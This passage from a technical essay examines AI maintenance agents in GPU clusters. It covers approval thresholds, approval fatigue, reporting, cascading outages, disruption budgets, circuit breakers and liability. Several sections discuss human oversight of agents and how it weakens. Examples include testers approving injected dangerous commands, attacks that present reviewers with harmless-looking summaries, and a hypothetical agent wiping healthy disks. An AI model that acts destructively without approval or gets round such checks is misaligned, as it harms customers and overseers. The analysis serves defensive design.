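The agent has to estimate $p$, and it may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure that a disk needs wiping, but is right in only 90% of such cases. Wiping without asking then loses 2,000 GPU-hours on average, and asking loses 450. The same overconfidence about a drain would do no harm, because 90% is still far above 28%.

Worse errors come from false assumptions that the estimate doesn't reflect. Google's engineers warn in their book on running large services that thoughtless automation "can create as many problems as it solves". One of their examples, according to notes on DEV Community, is a database system that left the first of its 12 disks unused. Because the first disk was idle, the automation assumed that none of the 12 was in use and all were safe to wipe. An agent reasoning this way would have put $p$ close to 1 and passed any threshold.

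The rule also treats each machine separately. If 50 nodes raise the same alarm within ten minutes of a driver update, one mistake about the cause makes all 50 estimates wrong. Once the spares run out, each needless repair also leaves a job waiting for the tests to finish. Asking takes less effort per node, because one question covers all 50. So the agent should ask about the group even if it would have drained any one of the nodes without asking.

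The threshold also depends on whose losses the operator counts. An operator judged on how fast faulty nodes leave the cluster may count the 16 GPU-hours of needless tests but not the 183 that the job's owner loses in a restart. $W$ is then 16, the threshold drops to 3%, and the owner loses GPU-hours to many false alarms.

Language-model agents raise a further problem because they often take many steps in a row. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, each passes the threshold for a drain, but the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that Horvitz's model covers only single decisions. They modelled how people supervise an agent (confirm, find the error, correct it, redo the work) and used the model to choose when the agent should stop for a check. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks with these intermediate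 checks took 13.5% less time than tasks with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

That result is encouraging for repairs that take many steps, but it depends on being able to redo the work. The agent can't recover a wiped disk that way, so it needs a check immediately before the wipe, even if the model would put the check somewhere else.

### What late notice loses

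A restart erases evidence held in memory, such as the stack traces that ByteRobust compares when a job hangs, and an engineer who reads the report an hour later can't recover it. Clear published cases of a diagnosis lost this way are hard to find, perhaps because a fault that leaves no evidence is hard to write up. Saving the process states and logs before restarting usually takes about a minute, so this loss is the easiest to avoid.

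Repeated repair can also hide a fault that keeps coming back. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. This happened on Lablup's cluster, where a GPU kept replacing failing memory rows until the server stopped recognising it. Meta's cluster had a similar problem on a larger scale with "lemon nodes", whose failures each looked ordinary on their own.

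A node like that can look healthy in the statistics. If it fails every ten days and returns after two hours of automatic repair, it is available more than 99% of the time. But if each failure makes the 1,000-GPU job wait 11 minutes, the job loses about 6,700 GPU-hours a year, almost a tenth of what the node can contribute. A limit on repair rounds within one stay, like Google's, wouldn't catch a node that passes its tests every time and fails again the following week. The report on each repair therefore needs to include the node's earlier repairs.

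People also lose track of a system that repairs itself. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken at night by an agent has no such preparation. The agent may already have moved jobs and used up spares, so the engineer's idea of what runs where is hours out of date, and they have to make their first decisions with very little information.

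Operators' skills also fade over months. Coding Blocks, summarising Google's chapter on automation, notes that people become worse at reasoning about a system as they lose practice in running it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

The experimental evidence is more mixed. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots planned less deeply when an autopilot was handling abnormal flying conditions, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot left them free to think. A study of pilots can't show the precise effect on data-centre engineers, but it does suggest that automation helps people in a crisis if it takes over routine work and they still know what it is doing.

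Finally, the person who could have stopped a mistake may not hear of it in time. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud (a large set of virtual machines and storage) belonging to the Australian pension fund UniSuper. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to a setting that Google's staff left blank when they set up the private cloud in early 2023. An internal tool filled in a one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. Google notifies customers before deletions they have requested, but UniSuper got no notice because it hadn't requested this one.

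UniSuper lost access on 2 May and came back online on 15 May, according to TechSpot's *Google discloses how they mistakenly erased $135 billion cloud customer account*. TechSpot reports that the fund also lost access to its backups, but Google says the backups in its storage service survived and were key to the recovery. The outage came from a scheduled deletion, not a repair, but an agent that wipes disks could fail in the same way. A message a week beforehand would almost certainly have prevented the outage, since UniSuper had every reason to object.

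### When approval becomes a formality

Asking first avoids these losses only if somebody considers each request. If a cluster has a failure every 15 minutes, its operators get 96 requests a day, which take more than three hours to answer at two minutes each. If each failure stops a job on the whole cluster and an answer takes ten minutes to arrive, the cluster is idle two thirds of the time while operators respond. The operators would soon approve all requests without considering them, and approval would usually be the right decision.

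Bainbridge described an older version of this problem. Plants made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on the question. Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with it and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automated check as a replacement for the requests, and this check blocked 89% of the same commands.

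Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. The testers also had nothing to lose in a test environment, so engineers responsible for a real cluster would probably refuse more often. The drop during a session may partly reflect that testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. But even if real engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

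This changes the rule for acting without asking. Let $c$ be the share of needless repairs that the person stops, and assume that the person never refuses a necessary one. Asking now saves only $cW$ when there is no fault, so the agent should act when

$$p > \frac{cW - H}{cW + L}$$

The table gives the thresholds for the earlier examples, again with $H = 0$. The 60% comes from an experiment, described below, in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

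| Needless repairs that the person stops | Threshold for the drain | Threshold for the wipe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 98% |
| 60%, as in Yan's experiment | 19% | 96% |
| 14%, as in Anthropic's | 5% | 84% |
| 5%, after many requests | 2% | 67% |

This is a good argument for not asking about the drain, but it doesn't justify going ahead with the wipe at 85%. At that probability, acting without asking loses 3,000 GPU-hours on average, about as many as asking an inattentive person. Asking an attentive person loses 425. The operator should therefore put some effort into ensuring that the few questions about wipes get a proper answer.

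Yan tested whether people supervise an assistant better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the participants had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and blocked about 20 percentage points less (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

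The rules failed mostly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. For example, 17 of the 29 people asked about permanently deleting an old work timesheet approved it. Some of the other actions were harmless (hardly anyone objected to a call to the airport to confirm a flight), and a wrong approval in a simulation has no real consequences. Still, participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so an operator can't rely on staff to notice that their approvals have become a formality.

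Part of the trouble is how often agents ask for approval and what their requests leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 problem reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves a script by name approves everything in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving out of fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals doesn't prove that they trust the agent. It recommends that each request show whether the user could reverse the action.

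People do push back when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. A maintenance agent could likewise ask for approval of a whole repair instead of each command. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a plan can't catch an error in its details, such as the wrong disk number. An automated check is better suited to that kind of error. Anthropic says its own check stopped an agent that was about to delete running training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. But the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

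An operator could test how attentive its approvers are by planting a few false requests, as the testers' employer did. Bainbridge objects to such methods because people stop trusting a system that seems to fail more often, so the operator should at least tell staff that it runs these tests.

### What to report, and when to wake someone

If the agent drains nodes without asking, its reports are what allows people to notice mistakes. A useful one might look like this (the details are invented):

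> At 03:12, the agent drained node 417 because GPU 5 gave wrong answers in two of three calculations with known answers. The estimated chance of a real fault is 90%. Job "vision-12" restarted from its 02:50 checkpoint and lost 22 minutes of work. The agent saved the process states and logs. This was the node's third drain in 30 days, and it passed its tests after the first two. A technician will swap GPU 5 at 09:00 unless someone cancels the order.

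The agent's summary covers the action, the evidence, the effect on other people's work, the node's history, and what happens next. The node's history matters most for finding recurring faults, and the last sentence gives the reader something to decide. The summary should link to the raw test results, because if misleading text in a log has fooled the agent, the summary will repeat the mistake. The Singapore Consensus cites work on attacks that present human reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

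A report has to arrive while its reader can still change the outcome. The owner of "vision-12" needs it at once, to check the restarted job or stop it. The operator needs it before the technician swaps the GPU. Before a wipe, the agent has to give enough notice for someone to copy the data.

If every report went to everyone, operators would ignore 96 messages a day as readily as 96 approval requests. Each job's owner can get the reports on that job immediately. Operators are better served by one summary per shift that groups repairs by cause and lists the nodes with repeated failures first. They can read it in the quarter of an hour before they take over, much as plant operators once used that time to prepare on the control-room floor. A dashboard alone isn't enough because, according to research Bainbridge cites, nobody can watch a display on which little happens for more than about half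 an hour.

Waking an engineer is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the cost. Suppose a night call costs 500 dollars in pay and lost sleep, which equals 200 GPU-hours at the earlier price of 20 dollars per node-hour. One drained eight-GPU node that waits six hours until morning loses 48 GPU-hours, so the agent should let the engineer sleep. A stalled job on 1,000 GPUs loses 6,000 GPU-hours in the same time, so the call is worthwhile if the engineer has even a 4% chance of getting the job running straight away.

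On this basis, an agent should wake someone when:

- a large job hasn't resumed after an automatic restart
- many machines raise the same alarm within a few minutes
- the spares have run out, or are about to
- an irreversible action can't wait until morning
- the agent or its monitoring has stopped working.

The last of these needs a separate alarm that goes off when the agent's regular signal stops, because a crashed agent can't report the crash.

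## How automatic repair can spread a failure, and the limits that stop it

An agent that keeps running on a wrong assumption can repeat the same harmful repair on thousands of machines before anyone reads a report, whereas a crashed agent makes no further changes. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Gunawi and colleagues' study of hundreds of cloud outages, in which automated responses caused about 30% of cascading failures (failures that set off others).

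Automatic repair can spread a failure in four ways:

- A bad check flags healthy machines everywhere, and the agent takes them out of service.
- The machines that remain can't carry the load, so they fail too.
- Two repair systems act against each other.
- The repair carries the fault to machines that didn't have it.

Operators have published detailed reports on outages of all four kinds. The five described here involved conventional automation, and no AI agent chose the harmful action. Some of the software was not strictly repair software. Google's was preparing for planned maintenance, and CrowdStrike's was distributing a security update. The cases still matter for AI agents because the damage depended on how many machines the software could change and how fast, and an AI agent with the same permissions could change just as many.

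### Healthy machines that fail a check

On 20 October 2025, AWS took healthy machines out of service because they were failing health checks. Its Network Load Balancer service spreads incoming requests over a customer's servers, and a separate system tests every machine involved and removes those that fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that another fault that night delayed the network settings for new servers. The checking system brought those servers into service before the settings arrived, so checks failed on working machines.

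The results kept switching between pass and fail, so machines repeatedly left service and came back. The extra work slowed the checking system down, and the delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. Some customers' remaining machines couldn't carry the load, and those customers' users got connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the errors.

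The failed checks also shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, while AWS was still having trouble starting new ones. Redshift, its data warehouse, had a related problem when credentials on some of its servers expired during the outage and automation tried to replace the servers. No replacements could start, so the affected databases were stuck partway through the process and couldn't answer queries. The last ones came back at 4:05 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the official end of the main outage. An agent should therefore confirm that a replacement is available before it takes a machine out of service.

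Ordinary false alarms affect a few machines at a time, but a check that depends on something shared, such as a network service, can fail on every machine at once.

### Too few machines left

Suppose that 100 machines share the work of answering requests and run at 80% load. If an agent takes 15 of them out of service, the other 85 have to do the work of 80 fully busy machines, so their load rises to 80/85, or about 94%.

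Response times rise steeply near full load. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random, the average response time is

$$T = \frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

where $S$ is the time that a request takes on an idle machine and $\rho$ is the load. At 94% load, requests take more than three times as long as at 80%. A check for slow machines may now flag some of the 85, although nothing is wrong with them. If it removes 10, demand exceeds capacity.

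| Machines in service | Load | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5 × S |
| 95, the minimum under a 5% disruption budget | 84% | 6.3 × S |
| 85 | 94% | 17 × S |
| 75 | 107% | Grows for as long as the overload lasts |

A 5% disruption budget would have held the load at 84%, because the agent could have removed only five machines. If the 15 machines had crashed on their own, the budget could not have kept them running. But if it counted machines that were already down, it would still have stopped the slowness check from removing another 10, and the service would have kept working, though slowly, at 94% load.

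This kind of overload affects clusters that answer requests, including those that run finished AI models for users. In a training cluster, the operator runs out of spares instead.

On 2 June 2019, Google lost too much network capacity at once. Google Cloud (2019) reports that its software was preparing for maintenance in one location and listed the jobs to stop there. Two wrong settings put the jobs that control the network on the list, and a bug let the software stop such jobs in other locations too. The network could run without them for several minutes, but then routes between some locations disappeared, and traffic congested the remaining links.

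Engineers received an alert within two minutes but needed more than an hour to find the cause and halt the automation, partly because their debugging tools had to use the congested network. Some had to travel to secure facilities built for such emergencies. Google also had to rebuild the control jobs' lost configuration, so full service returned only after 4 hours and 25 minutes. A maintenance agent could have the same problem if it needs the network to reverse a change that has damaged the network.

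At Amazon in April 2011, repair work used up the spare storage capacity. Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps copies of each on several machines. If a machine loses contact with another that holds a copy, it treats the other as failed and makes a new copy elsewhere. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) reports that a mistake during a network upgrade cut many of these machines off from one another. When engineers restored the network, the machines all began searching for space for new copies at once.

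The free space soon ran out, and about 13% of the volumes in that Availability Zone (one of several separate sites in a region) stopped responding. The machines kept searching for space without pausing long enough between tries, and the flood of connection attempts triggered a rare bug that crashed some of them, which left even more copies to replace. The cluster stopped getting worse only after almost 11 hours, when engineers found a way to block the useless searches. They then had to bring in servers from elsewhere in the region. AWS couldn't restore 0.07% of the zone's volumes to a consistent state.

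AWS later added spare capacity, made the software wait longer between attempts, and prioritised reconnecting to the old copies after a large interruption. The last change suggests that many of the new copies were unnecessary, because the old ones had only been unreachable.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The EBS cluster stayed overloaded long after the network was back. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the original condition is gone. Such a failure needs a trigger, such as a lost network connection, and a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded.

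Retries are a common feedback loop. If a program gets no answer in time, it sends its request again. Suppose all 100 machines in the example are back in service, but the service is still so overloaded that every request times out and the sender retries it once. The original requests need 80 machines and the retries need another 80, for a total of 160, so the service stays overloaded even though every machine is healthy. It recovers only if new requests fall below the capacity of 50 machines, because new requests and retries together then need fewer than 100.

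More generally, if senders retry each request $r$ times, a service can get stuck in this way when its normal load is above

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

of its capacity. With one retry the limit is 50%, and with three it is 25%. Few operators would want to leave three quarters of their machines idle, so they limit retries or make senders wait longer before each one.

A repair agent can create its own feedback loop. In an overloaded service every machine is slow, so an agent that removes slow machines keeps removing them, and each removal makes the rest slower. A removed machine passes its tests because it is idle, returns to service and is soon slow again. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes a standard framework that sorts metastable failures into four classes by whether the trigger and the feedback loop add work or reduce capacity. The agent's loop reduces capacity, so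 limiting retries wouldn't stop it.

AWS had a failure of this kind in October 2025. The software that manages the physical servers of EC2, its server rental service, has to renew a short-lived lease with each server, but couldn't while a database was unavailable. When the database recovered at 2:25 a.m., so many leases needed renewal that the renewals timed out before they finished, which added more renewals to the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14, engineers reduced the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28, three hours after the database recovered.

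An agent facing a metastable failure should likewise reduce incoming work before trying further repairs. Restarts alone may not help, because the queue can fill up again.

Metastable failures are rare, but they appear often among the worst outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier survey of 22 such failures at 11 organisations. More than half of the failures involved retries, and at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. A survey of well-known outages can't show how often smaller systems fail this way, since operators seldom publish reports on those failures.

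### Disruption budgets and circuit breakers

The right size for a disruption budget depends on the load. If the machines' normal load is $L$ and the highest acceptable load is $u$, automation can safely hold a share of

$$b = 1 - \frac{L}{u}$$

of the fleet out of service. With an upper limit of 90%, this is 11% at a normal load of 80%, 44% at a load of 50%, and only 2% at a load of 88%. A fixed budget of 5% would be needlessly strict at night and too loose at the busiest hour.

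When many machines really are broken, a budget leaves some of them in service. If 15 of the 100 machines return wrong answers, a budget of five leaves ten running, and roughly one request in ten gets a wrong answer. Extra capacity doesn't help in this case, so the agent should call a person as soon as the budget runs out.

Budgets also fail if they don't cover everything that can remove a machine. Two agents with separate budgets of 5% can together remove 10% of the machines. At Google, the problem crossed clusters and locations, so a budget within each cluster might not have helped. Google Cloud promised to make its cluster software reject such requests "regardless of origin". The limit works better there than in the program that sends the requests. A budget that only counts machines can also understate the harm of removing those that run important jobs, such as Google's network control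 jobs.

AWS responded to the failed health checks of 2025 with what it calls a velocity control, which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. It is essentially a disruption budget for the load-balancing service.

A circuit breaker stops the agent altogether. NVSentinel, NVIDIA's software for finding faulty GPU nodes and taking them out of service, has one. According to NVIDIA, NVSentinel only monitors nodes by default, and operators have to turn on the parts that cordon and repair them. NVIDIA's *Fault Quarantine* also describes a trial mode that records the actions NVSentinel would have taken, without taking them.

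NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker* describes a breaker that, by default, trips when NVSentinel cordons half of the GPU nodes within five minutes. The breaker then blocks new repairs until a person resets it, but repairs already under way continue. Operators can change the percentage and the period, or set a maximum number of nodes.

The breaker's threshold of half the nodes is high, because a cluster serving requests at 80% load is overloaded once it loses more than 20% of its nodes. The five-minute window is an even bigger weakness. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes, a bad check that led NVSentinel to cordon 20 nodes a minute would remove only 100 in any five minutes, so the breaker would never trip and the cluster would have no nodes left in service after 50 minutes. NVIDIA describes the breaker as the only automatic limit on how much of the fleet NVSentinel can take out of service. An operator should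 therefore add a limit on the total number of nodes out of service, regardless of how slowly they are removed.

The breaker can also prolong an outage. While it is tripped, NVSentinel ignores all health reports, including good ones, so a node that recovers stays cordoned. If a brief network problem made half the nodes fail their checks, those nodes would soon look healthy on the monitoring screen but remain idle until somebody acted. On a cluster with one or two GPU nodes, the first cordon trips the breaker.

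Resetting the breaker may trip it again, because NVSentinel by default works through all the reports that arrived during the stop. The operator can discard them instead, but may then miss a real fault. NVIDIA's *Runbook* tells operators to find and fix the cause, return the recovered nodes to service by hand, and only then reset the breaker. It also warns that the command for looking up a node's faults gives the same empty result when it fails as when the node is healthy.

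Other safety stops need a manual exit too. In the Google outage, the software that controls customers' private network connections entered a protective state in three regions. Connections there returned after engineers took the software out of that state, 50 minutes later than in a fourth region. Operators should practise the reset because they will probably need it during an outage.

### Repair systems that act against each other

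The AWS outage of October 2025 began with two copies of the same program. DynamoDB, the database that EC2 was waiting for, has an entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS describes a program that regularly writes new plans for this entry, and three others, called Enactors, that put the plans into effect. The three run independently at separate sites, so that one can carry on if another fails. Shortly before midnight, two of them collided:

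1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started work, but was unusually slow.
2. Another Enactor put a much newer plan into effect everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan for the main address with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor cleaned up by deleting old plans, including the one that had just come into use.

The main address was now empty, and programs that looked it up could no longer connect to DynamoDB. The deletion had also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers had to fix them by hand, and finished after more than two and a half hours.

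Each Enactor followed its instructions, but one acted on outdated information. Agents built on language models are at least as exposed to this, because they may spend minutes reading and reasoning before they act. In that time, another agent could restart the machine or give it a new job. An agent should recheck a machine's state immediately before acting. It is safer still if the tool that carries out the command rejects it when the state has changed since the agent last read it.

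A single coordinator can prevent many of these conflicts. Every repair system needs its approval before acting, so only one works on a given machine at a time, and one disruption budget covers them all. But repairs stop everywhere if the coordinator fails, and a mistake in it affects the whole fleet. AWS ran three Enactors to avoid depending on one. An operator can combine the two approaches by keeping several copies of the coordinator but letting only one approve repairs at any time.

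Machines should also keep working when the coordinator is down, a behaviour Google calls "fail static". While EC2's management software was failing, servers that customers had already started kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones. In 2019, Google's network could run this way for only a few minutes, and the company promised to extend the period.

### Repairs that carry the fault along

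Moving work off a failing machine is a good repair if the machine is at fault, but if the work itself is causing the failure, the move carries the fault to a healthy machine. This happened in Microsoft's Azure cloud on 29 February 2012.

Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* describes a failure in a small program that ran inside each virtual machine. When the program started, it created a security certificate and set the expiry date by adding one to the year. This gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the program stopped. The server waited 25 minutes for it, restarted the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures, the server treated its own hardware as faulty and reported this to the software managing its cluster. That software moved the server's virtual machines to other servers and started them there, where the program failed again.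 After another 75 minutes, those servers would report faulty hardware too.

Microsoft had a limit for such a case. Each cluster had about 1,000 servers, and if too many reported faulty hardware, automatic repair and updates stopped across the cluster. Some clusters hit the limit at 5:15 p.m. Pacific time, 75 minutes after the date changed in Azure's time zone. Alarms alerted engineers, who found the bug by 6:38. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed available, some with reduced capacity. This is good evidence for circuit breakers like this one, although a check that could tell software faults from hardware faults would have made it unnecessary here.

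The engineers then caused a second outage while fixing the first. They tested the corrected program on a test cluster and then on one production cluster before sending it to the rest. But seven clusters were in the middle of an update and needed a different package. Azure normally updates only some of an application's machines at a time, which takes many hours, but the engineers chose a "blast" update of all servers at once. The package contained a network component that didn't match the other software, and their test on a single server hadn't included the network. At 2:47 a.m., every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its connection, including those that had been healthy. Most were running again by 8:00, but some servers needed manual repair for the rest of the day.

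On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike sends frequent updates to help the software recognise new attacks. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one kind of update could refer to 21 pieces of information, while the software on the PC supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value, so the software tried to read information that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

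A checking program had approved the update because it also expected 21 pieces of information. CrowdStrike's preliminary report, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, said the company released the update on the basis of tests from March, trust in the checking program and the success of earlier updates. None of these covered the new part of the update.

CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. Each update goes to a small group of machines first, and the company watches for crashes before sending it to a larger group. Customers can also choose when and where to install it. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the machines it affected, it would have crashed about 80,000 machines, and CrowdStrike could have withdrawn it before it reached the rest.

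A maintenance agent can stage its repairs in the same way. If 50 nodes need the same repair, it can repair one or two, run the full tests and a real job on them, and then continue with the rest.

But staging works only for faults that appear during the wait. The leap-day bug was in both the old and the new version of Azure's software and did nothing until the date changed, when it appeared everywhere at once. The early group also has to be typical of the fleet, and the operator has to check the right things, as the missing network test shows. Staging also delays a repair that many customers need urgently. Microsoft fixed the network problem with another blast update, this time after testing the connections. That was defensible because the virtual machines in those clusters were already offline.

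### Testing the repair system with deliberate faults

Operators can look for these problems in advance by injecting faults. Kulkarni and colleagues, three of whose four members work at Meta, studied how well the usual tests cover the repair systems of a very large, unnamed operator. They divided each system into four layers: hardware, firmware (the software built into the hardware), management software that diagnoses faults, and a top layer that schedules repairs and jobs.

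An AI platform produced 72,550 repair tickets in four years of use, and 49% of them involved more than one layer. Only 528 involved all four layers, but these took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for single-layer tickets. An agent that spreads a failure would be most likely to create four-layer tickets.

The researchers drew a graph of how faults travel. Each point is a part of the system where a fault can show up, such as a GPU or the health checker. A link joins two points if they appear together in at least 50 tickets. The researchers counted how many links the operator's existing tests had exercised. They did the same for two newer platforms, using design documents because there were no tickets yet.

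| Platform | Existing tests | Links exercised | Cross-layer scenarios needed for all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, four years in use | 233 | 7 of 34 (21%) | 10 |
| Beta, in preparation | 459 | 7 of 29 (24%) | 12 |
| Gamma, in early preparation | 384 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9 |

More tests of the same type wouldn't have helped much, because each one only confirmed that a health check detected a particular hardware fault. None of them tested the firmware or the software that schedules repairs.

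The remedy is a program called ADA-ST, which chooses faults that travel through several layers. It gives every possible scenario a score:

$$\text{Score} = 0.4\,P + 0.3\,B + 0.3\,(1-C)$$

Here $P$ is how often the fault has occurred, $B$ is the share of the system it could reach, and $C$ is how much of its path earlier tests have covered. The program tests the fault with the highest score, updates $C$ and repeats. If a fault reaches an unexpected part of the system, the program adds the new link to the graph and plans further tests around it.

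In a simulation, ADA-ST reached every link with the numbers of scenarios in the last column. Full coverage was close to guaranteed, because the method assumes that a suitable scenario exists for every link. The scoring adds little, since scenarios picked at random from the same list needed a median of 14 instead of 12 on Beta, and 11 instead of 9 on Gamma. Nearly all the gain comes from testing across layers, which an operator can start doing without the program.

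Two parts may appear in the same ticket by coincidence, so a link between them doesn't prove that one fault caused the other. Kulkarni and colleagues report 80,493 tickets for one link, which is more than the whole collection contains, so that figure must count something else. A link counts as covered once a test has sent a fault along it, but the repair system may still respond badly.

The four tests on real hardware are more informative. All four confirmed the predicted paths, and three of them exposed a weakness that could mislead a maintenance agent:

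- A fault on a circuit board made some sensors disappear. The health checker examined only the sensors that it could read, so it raised no alarm.
- Signals for a coolant leak and an overheating GPU arrived together. The system recommended two separate urgent repairs, although a leak can cause overheating.
- The researchers changed a temperature limit in the firmware so that it reported a critical temperature on a cool machine. The monitoring software accepted the report without comparing it with the actual reading.

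In the remaining test, the firmware didn't report errors on a network adapter, but the health checker found them another way. The researchers estimate that the four tests together took less than 4% of the effort of Gamma's existing test plan.

The researchers list conflicts between automatic repairs, like the collision at AWS, as one of six kinds of fault, but none of the study's 31 simulated scenarios or four hardware tests is of that kind. An operator with several agents should test such conflicts separately, for example by delaying one agent in the middle of a repair while another works on the same node.

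### Would agents built on one model make the same mistake?

Suppose an operator has 20 clusters, each with its own agent, and a driver update causes the same misleading alarm in all of them. Each agent has a 2% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more agents misread it is about 1 in 26,000. If all 20 reason identically, the chance that they all misread it is 1 in 50. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the operator is far more likely to lose many clusters at once when the agents reason identically.

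Copies of conventional software are nearly identical, so running more of them protects against the loss of one copy but not against a mistake they all share. Each Azure cluster had its own controller to keep faults from spreading, but every new virtual machine had the same date bug. The three Enactors at AWS ran at separate sites but had the same design flaw.

Language models are less uniform, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Agents in different clusters also see different logs. But this variation helps only if wrong answers occur by chance. Claude Code and Stratus both missed the failing disk in SREGym every time, which may reflect shared errors, because both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Stratus also ran on another model, and the problem may have been hard for any agent.

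Success rates alone don't show how often two agents fail on the same problems. If each fails on 40% of problems, both could fail on anywhere from none to 40% of them, and if their errors were independent, both would fail on 16%. An operator can measure the overlap by giving both agents the same injected faults and counting how often they choose the same wrong repair. This measurement also shows whether one agent can usefully review the other's work, because a reviewer that shares most of the first agent's errors will approve most of its bad repairs.

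Using models from different companies probably reduces the overlap in agents' errors, but the models learn from much of the same public text and may read the same faulty sensor. A new version of a model can also change how every agent using it behaves on the same day. Operators should introduce it in a few clusters first, as they would a new device driver, and keep the disruption budget and the circuit breaker in separate software that the agents can't change.

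## Who answers for a repair no person approved

Disruption budgets and circuit breakers limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine who pays for it. An agent owns nothing and can't be sued, so the cost falls on the companies that made it, ran it or relied on it. If a person approved the repair, an investigation can start by asking that person why. If nobody did, the investigation depends on the contracts, on laws that mostly predate such agents, and on whatever the software recorded.

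### A lost training run

Suppose a cloud operator rents 128 nodes to a customer for a training job. A new GPU driver reports faults that don't exist, and the operator's agent, which runs on a language model, treats them as real. Within minutes it drains 12 healthy nodes and reinstalls their software, which wipes their disks.

The job kept its checkpoint on those disks. The nodes were paired, and each stored its own part of the checkpoint and a copy of its partner's part. The 12 nodes included one complete pair, so both nodes' parts are gone, and the rest of the checkpoint is useless without them. The customer last saved a checkpoint elsewhere ten days ago, so ten days of work are lost. At $20 per node-hour, that work cost about $614,000.

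| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's permission to wipe disks, and the limit of 10% of nodes out of service | That customers keep checkpoints on local disks | The agent misread the alarm |
| Agent's vendor | The agent's instructions, tools and default settings | That another customer had reported the same false alarm a day earlier | Its manual recommended a limit of 5% |
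| Model's developer | The model's training and updates | How often the model acts on misleading evidence in tests | It had no access to the cluster |
| Hardware maker | The driver and its error codes | That the new driver reported false faults | An error code is no reason to wipe a disk |
| Customer | Where it saved checkpoints | That any node can fail | Nobody warned it before the wipe |

The operator has the weakest position. If the agent had only drained the machine, the job would have had to restart once and could have resumed from its checkpoint. The wipe caused the loss, and the operator had let the agent wipe disks without asking. The customer's contract is also with the operator, so the operator should compensate the customer first and then recover what it can from its suppliers. The vendor should contribute if it shipped the agent with wiping turned on or kept quiet about the earlier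 false alarm. The customer should bear part of the loss because it went ten days without a copy elsewhere.

The raised limit is harder to judge. If the agent wipes $n$ of the 128 nodes at random, the chance that they include at least one complete pair is

$$1-\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{128-2k}{128-k}$$

where each factor is the chance that the next node isn't the partner of one already wiped. For 12 nodes this gives 43%. A 5% limit would have stopped the agent at six nodes, where the chance is 12%. Since the customer did lose the run, there is about a 73% chance that the lower limit would have saved it, which might satisfy a court that asks whether the higher limit more likely than not caused the loss. But nobody needs to argue about odds if a log shows the order in which the agent wiped the nodes. If the first six already included a pair, the higher limit made no difference.

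### What contracts settle

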